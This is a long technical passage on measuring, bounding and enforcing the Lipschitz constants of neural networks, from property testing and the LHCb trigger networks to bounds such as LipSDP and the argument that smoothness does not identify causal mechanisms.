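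Most targets rise in some places and fall in others, so Armstrong proposed dividing the input space into parts and forcing the network to be monotone in each. The designer then has to know where the target switches between rising and falling, and this knowledge, like L*, must come from outside the network. Armstrong said monotonicity was easy to enforce in adaptive logic networks, the trees of logic gates he worked on. He was not sure anyone could enforce it in ordinary networks, because they compute every output using both positive and negative weights.

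### What pairs of inputs can establish

To apply the error inequality, testers need an upper bound on L, but testing inputs gives them only a lower bound. In the 1992 network, the outputs at 0 and 1/2 differ by 40, so L is at least 80. The outputs at 0.2 and 0.3 raise this lower bound to about 305. Either pair refutes a claim that L = 10, but pairs of integers never give a slope above 0.002. No finite set of pairs can confirm a claimed constant, because there could always be a narrow spike between the tested inputs.

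If the inputs can take only finitely many values, one could in principle check every pair, but there are usually too many. Jha and Raskhodnikova (2011), in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*, note that deciding exactly whether a function satisfies a Lipschitz bound is hard even when the function's full description is available. The problem is NP-hard if the function is given as a logic circuit, and no algorithm can solve it in every case if the function is given as an arbitrary program.

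Property testing therefore addresses an easier question. A function is ε-far from Lipschitz if one would have to change its output on at least a fraction ε of all inputs to bring its constant down to the claimed value. A tester must accept functions that have the claimed constant and reject functions that are ε-far with a probability of at least 2/3. It may give either verdict on functions in between.

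When each input is 0 or 1, their tester first tries random points and checks that the outputs are not too far apart. It then picks random pairs of points that differ in a single input, and rejects the function if any pair's outputs differ by more than the claimed constant allows. This works because a function that is far from Lipschitz must break the limit at many such pairs. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2012) gave a sharper analysis, which implies that such a function breaks the limit at a fraction of at least ε/d of these pairs, where d is the number of inputs.

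With 100 such inputs, there are about 10^30 possible combinations. If a network is 1%-far from Lipschitz, at least one pair in 10,000 breaks the limit. By the rule of three, testing 30,000 random pairs without finding a violation rejects this possibility with 95% confidence. For inputs with k levels each, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri's method needs a number of trials proportional to d·log(k)/ε. It can also test for monotonicity with the same number of trials. Neither check requires knowing the correct answers, because both compare the network's outputs only with each other.

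The conclusion is much weaker, though. Suppose the inputs to the 1992 network range from −500 to 500 in small steps. Changing its outputs only for inputs between 0 and 1, a thousandth of the range, would make it almost perfectly flat. The network is therefore not 1%-far from having a tiny Lipschitz constant, and a tester with ε = 1% may accept it. The definition counts how many outputs would have to change, not by how much, so even a spike of a million in that interval would make no difference. Passing such a test therefore doesn't justify using the error inequality, which requires the limit to hold for every pair of inputs.

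*Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (2012) lets some inputs count more than others when measuring the share of wrong outputs, which is useful if a network will receive some inputs much more often than others. It requires the coordinates of an input to vary independently. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) gives a tester that must also accept functions that are nearly Lipschitz, which an ordinary tester may reject over a single pair of inputs that violates the bound. The number of trials then grows roughly like 2 to the power of √d.

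One can also repair a function instead of testing it. Jha and Raskhodnikova describe a filter that evaluates the function at multiple inputs and, where necessary, changes the output so that the repaired function has the required Lipschitz constant everywhere. But for d input variables with n levels each, the filter needs on the order of (log n + 1)^d evaluations per output, which is tens of billions for ten variables with a thousand levels each.

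### Networks with the limits built in

Building the limits into the network from the start takes less work. Physicists have done this at LHCb, an experiment at CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. The detector records about 4 terabytes of data per second, and a system called the trigger has to reduce this by a factor of about 400 as the data come in. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) stresses that discarded collisions are lost for good.

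One of the trigger's main tasks is to find particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These typically fly about a centimetre before decaying into particles with a lot of momentum at right angles to the beam. In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) first trained an ordinary network on simulated collisions. It learned to reject candidates that had decayed very far from the collision. This improved its score, because in the simulation such long distances more often have other causes, such as particles hitting detector material. But physicists are especially interested in the longest-lived particles, and undiscovered kinds, which the simulation couldn't include, might live even longer.

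Kitouni and colleagues therefore wanted a network whose output never falls when certain inputs rise and does not change much when measurements are slightly off. They built it in two steps.

The first step is to train a network g whose Lipschitz constant is at most a chosen number λ, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all inputs. During training, if the absolute values of the weights from a unit to the next layer add up to more than a limit, those weights are scaled down. A change in one unit then causes a total change in the next layer of at most the limit times its size. The limits of successive layers multiply, so each of m layers gets the limit λ^(1/m), which is about 1.26 for λ = 2 and three layers.

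Between layers, the network sorts groups of numbers by size, an operation called GroupSort. Sorting never increases the total difference between two lists, so it doesn't raise the Lipschitz constant. The more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't raise it either, but it removes differences between negative inputs. With weights limited to a constant of 1, a network that uses ReLU cannot represent |x|.

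The second step adds a simple term for the inputs in which the output should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of these inputs).

The slope of g in each input is between −λ and λ, so the slope of f in these inputs is between 0 and 2λ. The output therefore never falls when one of them rises and the others stay the same. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) emphasize in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* that this holds even where there are no training data. It guarantees the direction of the change, but not that the amount is correct.

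The choice of λ requires judgement. Williams (2023), in *Robust & Monotonic Neural Networks for Particle Physics & Beyond*, explains that physicists decide before training how small a difference in each input can be meaningful, and rescale the inputs accordingly. Delaney and colleagues chose values of λ that performed well and were compatible with the detector's resolution, such as λ = 1.75 for two-particle candidates. Both choices draw on the kind of outside knowledge that L* requires.

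The trigger keeps a candidate if its score is above a threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold by a margin m, the decision cannot change as long as the rescaled inputs change by less than m/(2λ) in total. With λ = 2 and m = 0.4, that limit is 0.1. This guarantee holds whether or not the decision is correct.

The constant also means little without the margin. Kitouni and colleagues point out that dividing a classifier's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions. Its margins shrink by the same factor, so it is no more robust than before. A Lipschitz limit alone does not prevent a network from memorizing random labels either. Nolte and colleagues trained networks with a limited constant to fit such labels on standard image collections with 100% accuracy.

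### How the LHCb networks perform

In simulations by Kitouni and colleagues, the new network kept a nearly constant share of the particles that lived longer than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In exchange, it lost a few per cent of the particles overall. It had four inputs and three layers of 20 units, and ran four times faster than the decision trees it was meant to replace. Its results varied by only about 0.1% across about a thousand training runs with different random seeds. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that LHCb's new networks also select particles better than the decision trees from the previous period of data taking.

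Monotonicity in a network's inputs does not guarantee monotonicity in the quantity physicists care about, such as how far a particle flew. Delaney and colleagues' network kept more of the particles that had flown very far than an unconstrained network did, but the fraction it kept still dropped at the greatest distances. They had enforced monotonicity in only four of the nine inputs, and the other five can look more like background at such distances.

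*Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem grew. The network never receives the particle's lifetime, only measurements related to it. The average number of visible collisions per crossing of the proton bunches has risen from 1.1 to 5.3, so the software more often combines tracks from different collisions into a false particle that appears long-lived. This background can lead a network to penalize long lifetimes. For one simulated decay into two-particle candidates, the share that the trigger kept fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each additional picosecond beyond four. Adding a training penalty for unwanted dependence on lifetime reduced this drop to 1.1 points.

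The clearest evidence about the Lipschitz limit itself comes from networks that identify muons and electrons. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) chose the smallest Lipschitz constant that did not reduce performance on held-out simulated data. They compared each network with an otherwise identical one that had practically no limit. The two performed the same under normal conditions, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished them.

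The difference appeared when the researchers distorted the simulated detector. When they moved two of the muon stations 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the limited network still identified 83% of muons and the unlimited one 75%, at the same rate of false alarms. When they made the traces that electrons leave in the detector 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%. Small distortions hardly affected either network, and LHCb does not expect its muon stations to move by as much as 20 millimetres. A tighter limit would have helped more against large distortions but worsened performance under normal conditions, so Casais Vidal and colleagues did not tighten it.

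## How is the Lipschitz constant of a network measured?

The error inequality requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. Such a bound can be computed from the network's weights, but not from sampled inputs alone. The computed bound is often far too large, and getting close to the true value takes a lot of computation.

### Slopes at sampled inputs

For a smooth network with one input and one output, L is the steepest slope on its graph. With several inputs and outputs, the slopes at an input x form a matrix J(x), called the Jacobian, with one entry for each combination of an input and an output. Its spectral norm ‖J(x)‖ is the largest factor by which multiplying by J(x) can lengthen a vector. Then

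L = sup ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs x,

where sup means the least upper bound. The largest norm in any sample of inputs is therefore a lower bound on L.

Armstrong's three-unit network from 1992 has the slope

f′(x) = 1600·[h₂(1 − h₂) − h₁(1 − h₁)].

The slope is about −0.07 at x = 0, 0.07 at x = 1 and practically zero at every other integer. It is steepest in the middle of the two steps, at −400 when x = 1/4 and 400 when x = 3/4. Sampling at the integers therefore gives a lower bound more than 5,000 times too small. An engineer who mistook this bound for L would conclude that the output at x = 1/2 is within 0.04 of zero, but it is −40.

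A slope describes the function only very close to one input, so slopes at the test points reveal as little about the gaps between them as outputs do. In this network, even adding the slope at x = 1/2 would not help, because the contributions of the two steps cancel at the bottom of the dip and the slope there is exactly zero. The outputs at 0 and 1/2 are more useful, since they give a lower bound of 80 on the Lipschitz constant. Random sampling needs many inputs. If a thousand inputs are drawn at random between −500 and 500, there is about an 84% chance that the slope is not above 200 at any of them.

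In trained networks, the steepest slope at any training example usually gives a tighter lower bound on the Lipschitz constant than the steepest line between two examples. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the two on a small network at several stages of training. At the last stage, the first measure was 19.4 and the second only 8.8.

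Computing slopes takes a lot of computation in large networks, though. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs, and the Jacobian for each has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing all of these Jacobians once would take almost as much computation as training ResNet-50, so they used samples of 200,000 photographs. For the smaller ResNet-18, the samples gave an average lower bound of 249, about 11% below the value for the full training set.

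### Extrapolating to the steepest slope

CLEVER, a method from 2018, tries to estimate the steepest slope near an input, even though the slopes it samples probably don't include the steepest one. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, it repeatedly samples slopes within a chosen distance of the input and records the largest in each sample. According to a theorem of extreme-value statistics, the maximum of a large sample can follow only three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual slopes. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima and takes its upper end as the local Lipschitz constant, which is L restricted to that region.

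For a classifier, CLEVER applies this to the difference between the scores of the predicted class and another class. Dividing the difference at a given input by the estimated constant gives an estimate of how far that input can move before the classifier predicts the other class. Luo and colleagues note that such estimates are often close but are not guarantees.

Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, objected that the method can fail when gradients are flat. For example, suppose the hidden units' input weights in the 1992 network are 40,000 instead of 40, with the steps still at 1/4 and 3/4. The output still falls by 40 at x = 1/4, but almost the entire drop now takes place within a thousandth of a unit. If we sample 500 inputs between −1/2 and 1/2, there is a 70% chance that none has a slope steeper than 1. In that case, almost all of the sampled slopes are practically zero, and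 no curve fitted to them would reveal that the steepest slope is 400,000. Extrapolation assumes that the steepest slopes are extreme cases of what the sample contains, and this assumption fails when a narrow steep region separates two flat ones.

### Searching for a violation

Instead of sampling blindly, testers can search for a pair of inputs that refutes a claimed constant c. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the input space into overlapping regions and look in each one for inputs x₁ and x₂ such that

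|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| − c·|x₁ − x₂| > 0.

The search starts from a representative input in the region and looks for a second input whose output is as different as possible. If this pair does not refute the claim, the search keeps the second input, replaces the first, and continues alternating between the two. It uses compass search, which tries steps in fixed directions and needs no gradients, so flat gradients are less of a problem.

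Suppose someone claims that c = 10 for the 1992 network. A search from x = 0 that can move up to half a unit either way finds lower outputs to the right. At x = 1/4 the output is −20, which gives a slope of magnitude 80 from the starting point and refutes the claim. A search from x = 5 fails to refute it, because the output between 4.5 and 5.5 is constant to the computer's precision. Covering the whole input space with search regions would solve this problem for one input, but with ten inputs the number of regions grows as fast as the grids of test points did.

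### Upper bounds from the weights

An upper bound has to cover inputs that nobody has tried, so it has to come from the network's weights. A layer's weight matrix W can lengthen a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most ‖W‖, and the fixed function that follows has a known constant s, which is 1 for ReLU. As in the LHCb networks, the limits of all m layers multiply:

L ≤ (s₁·‖W₁‖)·(s₂·‖W₂‖)·…·(sₘ·‖Wₘ‖).

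This takes little computation. The standard method for finding ‖W‖, power iteration, starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescaling it to length 1 each time. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest stretching factors of W, the error after T rounds is roughly proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T. The estimate approaches ‖W‖ from below, so a strict guarantee has to allow for the remaining error.

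The hidden units of the 1992 network have input weights of −40 and 40, and both output weights are 40. The input and output weight matrices therefore each have a norm of 40√2, or about 56.6. The hidden units use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose steepest slope is 1/4. The output unit only adds its weighted inputs, so the bound is 56.6 × 1/4 × 56.6 = 800. Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier paper had given the sigmoid's constant as 1. With that value the bound would be 3,200, which is still valid but four times as large.

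Even 800 is twice the true constant. The product is correct only if the first layer's output points in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and in this network the two directions are perpendicular. When x rises, the total input to one hidden unit falls and the total input to the other rises by the same amount, but the output is most sensitive to both units rising together. The output changes fastest when one unit is at its steepest and the other is flat, which gives the true constant of 400. SeqLip, a method from 2018, corrects the product for such misalignment between neighbouring layers, and its formula gives exactly 400 here. If the relevant directions in wide layers were random and independent, which they are not in trained networks, the correction would be a factor of about 1/π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 1/30,000 for ten layers.

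LipSDP, from 2019, bounds L using all the layers together. It relies on the fact that when the input of a sigmoid unit changes, its output changes in the same direction by between 0 and 1/4 of that amount. The method assigns each hidden unit a non-negative multiplier and builds a matrix from the multipliers, the weights and a number t. If the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, √t is an upper bound on L. Finding the multipliers that allow the smallest t is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem with reliable solution methods. For the 1992 network, we can give both hidden units the same multiplier λ. The condition then becomes λ ≥ 1600 and t ≥ 100λ, so the smallest t is 160,000 and the bound is again 400.

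The matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit. For the 1992 network it is three by three, but for a network with 50,000 units it would have more than two billion entries.

| Method, applied to the 1992 network | Result | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs at pairs of integers | 0.002 | lower |
| Slopes at integers | 0.07 | lower |
| Outputs at 0 and 1/2 | 80 | lower |
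| Slope at 1/4 | 400 | lower |
| Product of norms | 800 | upper |
| SeqLip | 400 | upper |
| LipSDP | 400 | upper |

The last two methods found the steep part of the network without evaluating the network at any input. Upper bounds can also show where to test if they are calculated for separate regions. When x is within 0.1 of zero, the first hidden unit is far from its steep part, and the bound for this region is about 4. The same calculation gives 400 for a region around x = 1/4. Fast-Lip, another method from 2018, calculates bounds like these for ReLU networks by working out which units must stay on, or stay off, throughout a region.

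### Exact computation

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on and passes its total through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear and has a single Jacobian. But 100 units have about 10^30 on/off combinations, and we also have to work out which of them occur for actual inputs. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, and under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of such problems, no fast method guarantees even a good approximation.

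LipMIP (2020) nevertheless computes the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region, for two common ways of measuring distance. It writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here they are 0 or 1, depending on whether each ReLU is off or on. Standard solvers can often rule out many combinations of these settings at once.

Luo and colleagues conclude that exact methods are still only practical for small networks. LipSDP gives strong guarantees but needs a lot of computation, while the product of norms can be computed for very large networks but is usually loose. Computing tight bounds for large networks such as transformers remains an open problem. Khromov and Singh decided against the tighter methods because these would have restricted them to small datasets such as handwritten digits, or at most CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel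 photographs.

### Guarantees for most pairs of inputs

Since a global bound is hard to prove and many networks would fail it, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, propose a weaker requirement. Draw two inputs x and x′ at random from the distribution that the network will face. The network satisfies the requirement if

P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ k·|x − x′|, given that |x − x′| ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

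All but a share ε of nearby input pairs must satisfy the Lipschitz bound k. To prove this, Mangal and colleagues use a second network, a generator that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. Their algorithm takes a box of these random numbers, computes a larger box that must contain all the resulting inputs, and bounds the first network's Lipschitz constant over that larger box. If the bound is at most k, the probability of the original box counts towards the required 1 − ε. This covers every input in the box, unlike a test on sampled pairs, but the result is only as reliable as the generator's match to real inputs.

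Like property testing, the requirement permits rare but severe failures. If inputs to the 1992 network are equally likely to fall anywhere between −500 and 500, the network meets the requirement for k = 1, r = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, despite the dip. If the inputs always lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the network meets it for k = 1 without exception, although its output is wrong by about 40 every time.

### Lower and upper bounds in trained networks

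For ResNet-50, Khromov and Singh found that the product of norms exceeded the lower bound from sampled slopes by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10^27 before training. It gets this large because the layers' factors multiply. Many layers in this network add their input to their output. If the rest of such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the layer's factor is 2, and 50 such layers would give 2^50, about 10^15.

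An upper bound this large is useless for any guarantee, but that does not show that the lower bound is accurate. Khromov and Singh checked the lower bound on a network with only two inputs, where they could sample densely. They trained the network to separate three overlapping groups of points, 45 points in all. The steepest slope at any training point was 135.8. Among a million inputs spread over the whole square, the steepest slope was 144.2, only 6% higher, and the product of norms was 389.1. The steepest slopes lay along the boundaries between the classes, and some training points were close to those boundaries.

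A million points cannot cover the space of all photographs, so Khromov and Singh also measured ResNet-18's slopes at averages of pairs drawn from the 1,000 photographs with the steepest slopes. The slopes at these averages were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two. In a similar check on a small network, they included mixtures of two examples in proportions such as 30 to 70. That check would have revealed the steep slope in the 1992 network, which reaches 168 at a 30-to-70 mixture of the inputs 0 and 1. These checks are good evidence that ordinary training rarely leaves very steep slopes between examples, as DeMers and Fahlman expected in 1992, but much weaker evidence about inputs that do not lie between examples.

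Training makes networks steeper. In networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound grew 10-fold.

Width has a more surprising effect. For convolutional networks (a common type for images) trained on CIFAR-10, these were the lower bounds in one set of training runs:

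| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope at a training image | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The number of weights passes the number of training images, 50,000, between widths 11 and 12. Networks near this point have barely enough weights to fit all the images, and the functions they learn bend sharply to do so. Wider networks can fit the images in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. The error on new images followed a similar curve, rising to a peak and then falling. Khromov and Singh suggest that this built-in smoothing may be one reason explicit limits on the Lipschitz constant have had little practical use outside some specialized areas.

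They also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The steepest slope at first rose with the share of shuffled labels, because the network had to give different answers to similar images. It fell once there were too many shuffled labels for the network to memorize. In the extreme case, where the labels are random and the network cannot memorize any of them, it does best by giving the same average answer for every input, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

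Luo and colleagues, by contrast, report that more label noise lowers the product of norms. The findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns a lower bound and the product of norms is an upper bound. The two bounds can also change independently in other experiments. When Khromov and Singh trained a small network with an added penalty on its steepest sampled slope, its error on new data fell while the product of norms hardly changed.

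### Networks with a fixed constant

If the Lipschitz constant of every layer is limited during training, as the LHCb physicists did, the network's constant doesn't need to be measured afterward. Spectral normalization limits each layer by dividing its weight matrix by the matrix's norm. For the 1992 network, this would reduce the product bound from 800 to 1/4. A gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes at sampled inputs, is less reliable because, like measuring slopes at those inputs, it can miss steep slopes between them. For example, the 1992 network is almost flat at the integers, so a penalty applied there would have almost no slope to reduce.

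Layer-by-layer limits can make a network flatter than intended. If each layer is allowed to preserve differences between inputs but shrinks them by a fifth, only 11% of the original difference remains after ten layers. Engineers can reduce this loss with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector, and with the sorting operation that the LHCb networks use in place of ReLU. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training, which takes extra computation. One is to repeatedly replace a matrix with a better approximation to the nearest orthogonal one.

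How much a limit on the Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy depends on the task. If a network has to predict a quantity that changes by 10 when the input changes by 1, a limit of L = 1 makes large errors unavoidable. A classifier can make the same decisions if all its scores are scaled down, but in practice small scores can make training harder. When Khromov and Singh limited the product of norms to 1, they multiplied the outputs by 40 so that the network could still fit the data, which raised the limit for the whole function to 40.

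The more basic drawback for a classifier is that certifying its decisions can reduce its accuracy. As with the LHCb trigger, the certificate depends on the margin. If the winning score leads by m, no change to the input smaller than m/(√2·L) in straight-line distance can alter the decision. But if two images of different classes are a distance of 1 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and guarantee both decisions against changes larger than 0.5, because the image halfway between them would have to belong to both classes. Engineers who demand more robustness may therefore have to accept more wrong answers.

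### Why transformers are harder

Language models are usually transformers, which represent each token of a text as a list of numbers and combine these lists through an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes a score for every token in the text. In the standard version, the score is a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and attention uses these weights to average the tokens' lists.

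This operation has no Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are three tokens with one number each, 0, a and −a, and every weight matrix is 1. The first token's scores are then all 0, so its output is the average of the three values, which is also 0. If we raise the first token slightly to δ, its scores for the other two become δa and −δa. This shifts an amount of weight proportional to δa from −a to a, and because these values are 2a apart, the output rises. The exact slope is (2a² + 1)/3, which is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

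Attention does have a local Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, and Luo and colleagues list several formulas for bounding it. Most transformers also rescale each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which keeps them from becoming large. The slope of this rescaling grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, so its basic form has no Lipschitz constant either.

Researchers have tried changing the architecture. One version of attention computes scores from the distance between two lists instead of their dot product. Its bound no longer depends on the size of the inputs, but it grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n·log n. LipsFormer (2023) replaces several parts of the transformer, including the rescaling step, mainly to make training more stable. The bound on its attention grows as n². Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 increases the first bound about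 17-fold and the second 10,000-fold.

JaSMin, a method from 2025, keeps standard attention and adds a penalty during training. The penalty is based on a local bound that depends on how strongly the attention weights react to a change in the scores. They react most when the weight is split evenly between two tokens, only a little when it is spread evenly over many, and hardly at all when nearly all of it is on one token. The penalty favours patterns that react weakly, so it can make the network less sensitive around its training inputs. Standard attention still has no global Lipschitz constant, so Khromov and Singh could report only lower bounds for the vision transformers they measured.

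## Does smoothness distinguish causes from correlations?

A small Lipschitz constant limits a network's error near its test points. It is tempting to think that it also shows that an accurate network has found the mechanism behind the data. The argument has two premises:

- Mechanisms in nature are continuous, so a small change in a cause produces a small change in its effect.
- A network that has memorized its examples, or patched together unrelated rules, has a jagged output.

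If both are true, it seems to follow that a smooth and accurate network has probably learned the mechanism.

### Smooth mechanisms and jagged memories

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, trace the idea that mechanisms are continuous to Leibniz, who held that nature makes no jumps. They state it as a "law of continuity", under which universal continuous laws govern the world. If the law holds, they write, one could justify the hope that trained models identify the underlying mechanism rather than merely imitate it on familiar inputs. They call this an "intuitive belief" and do not propose smoothness as a test of a particular network.

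Even if every law of nature is continuous, continuity does not limit how steep a law can be. Laws also run from cause to effect, whereas most machine learning tasks go from effect to cause, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out. For example, a network that reads handwriting has to infer the intended digit from the ink. A smooth function can have a very steep inverse. One of their examples is x + sin x, whose slope never exceeds 2. It is flat at x = π, so its inverse is infinitely steep there. Just above that point, raising the output by 0.001 requires raising x by about 0.18. A network with a small Lipschitz constant could not correctly infer the cause from the effect in this case, even though the mechanism is smooth, and some other targets are not even continuous.

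A memorized fit can be smooth. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) describes a smooth function that can memorize any set of labels. In a simple version, take n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and give each an arbitrary label, 1 or −1. If d is large, most pairs of points are about 1.4 apart, and with high probability no two are closer than 1. Center a tent-shaped bump of height 1 and radius 1/2 on each point, pointing up for a label of 1 and down for −1. The bumps do not overlap, so the function has the right value at every point, and its Lipschitz constant is only 2. Like Armstrong's, this function is a look-up table. It stores d coordinates and a label for each example, n(d + 1) numbers in all.

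Trained networks can also memorize smoothly. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports this for image classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. The output was sharpest in networks barely large enough to fit all the examples, as Khromov and Singh also found. Large networks were smooth around mislabelled images, so they confidently gave the wrong label to nearby images too. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant also rises and then falls as networks get larger.

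As with Armstrong's table, a held-out test would usually expose the tents, because a new random point on the sphere almost certainly lies outside every tent. So once a network has done well on held-out data, a more serious worry than pure memorization is that its success comes from a spurious feature. The argument doesn't imply that a rule using such a feature is jagged.

### A smoother, more accurate and non-causal predictor

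An example adapted from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows that the conclusion can be false even when all the mechanisms are smooth. Let X₁ be the temperature outdoors, Y the temperature in an unheated shed, and X₂ the reading of a thermometer in the shed:

Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M.

The noise terms N and M have mean zero and do not depend on each other or on X₁. N has variance s and M has variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The causal predictor, X₁, is off by N, so its mean squared error is s.

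To find the best linear predictor, give X₁ a weight of a and X₂ a weight of b. The error is then

Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)·X₁ + (1 − b)·N − b·M.

Choosing a = 1 − b removes the first term and leaves the others unchanged. The mean squared error is then (1 − b)²·s + b², which is smallest when b = s/(1 + s). The best predictor is therefore

(X₁ + s·X₂)/(1 + s),

with a mean squared error of s/(1 + s). It is a weighted average of two estimates of the shed's temperature, and the less noisy estimate gets more weight. If the noise is normally distributed, no other function of the two inputs does better.

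With straight-line distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear predictor is √(a² + b²). For s = 1, both weights are 0.5, so the constant is √0.5, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

| | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Mean squared error | Lipschitz constant | Change in prediction if someone raises X₂ by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor, s = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best predictor, s = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
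| Causal predictor, s = 4 | 1 and 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Best predictor, s = 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.6 |

For every positive s, the non-causal predictor is more accurate, because s/(1 + s) is less than s, and smoother, because √(1 + s²)/(1 + s) is less than 1. Anyone who chose between the two by accuracy and smoothness would reject the causal one.

The difference appears when someone intervenes on the thermometer. Suppose s = 1 and someone warms the bulb with a finger until the reading is 2 degrees higher. The prediction rises by 1 degree, but the shed is no warmer. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a more drastic intervention, setting X₂ to a million, which would make the prediction wrong by about half a million degrees. The causal predictor's error would not change.

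A change in the weather, by contrast, would not reveal the problem. If it gets 2 degrees warmer outdoors, the shed temperature and the reading both rise by 2 degrees, and the non-causal predictor's output correctly rises by 2 degrees as well.

Now suppose someone moves the thermometer to a shed where the temperature varies more for other reasons, so that s = 4. The best weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8, because X₁ now predicts the shed's temperature less accurately. The slope of Y on X₁ alone is still 1, because the mechanism linking them has not changed. Methods that compare several environments use this difference, but a Lipschitz constant calculated in one environment cannot reveal it.

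The non-causal predictor is smoother because it spreads its weight over more inputs. With 99 thermometers with independent errors and s = 1, the best predictor gives every input, including X₁, a weight of 0.01. Its mean squared error is 0.01 and its Lipschitz constant is 0.1. Outcomes often leave many traces, such as the symptoms of a disease, and averaging them can produce a predictor that is both accurate and smooth. In such cases, a training penalty on steep slopes could make a network rely even less on the cause.

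Changing the units of measurement can reverse the ranking. If the single thermometer's scale were in units of ten degrees, the weight on its reading would be 5 instead of 0.5. The non-causal predictor would then have a constant of about 5, and the causal one would be smoother. The causal relationships are the same in either unit, so neither ranking is evidence about causes.

Both premises of the original argument are compatible with this example, in which every mechanism is linear and the non-causal predictor has not memorized anything. The argument fails because it treats memorization and patchwork as the only alternatives to the mechanism. Adding a premise that the network uses no spurious features would repair the argument only by assuming what it was meant to show. Even the weaker claim that smoothness makes the mechanism more likely requires spurious rules to be jagged more often than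 mechanisms are, and the averaging of traces gives a reason to doubt this.

The non-causal predictor can still forecast well. Reading the thermometer is a sensible way to find out how warm the shed is. The predictor would mislead people only if they used it to decide how to warm the shed, or kept using it after something had disturbed the thermometer.

### When a small constant rules out memorized noise

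Smoothness is better evidence about whether a network has memorized noise. Suppose the labels are partly random, so that even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ². A network whose training error is clearly below σ² must have fitted some of the randomness. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, under certain conditions, the Lipschitz constant of such a network is at least of the order of

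√(nd/p),

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and p the number of weights. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and it assumes that the inputs have been scaled to a typical length of about 1.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are 1 or −1 at random. Take a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. For many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, so it can't be close to 1 on a sizeable share of inputs and close to −1 on another. The smaller of these shares is at most about e^(−d/L²). Since roughly half the labels are of each kind, the chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can compute roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about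 e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

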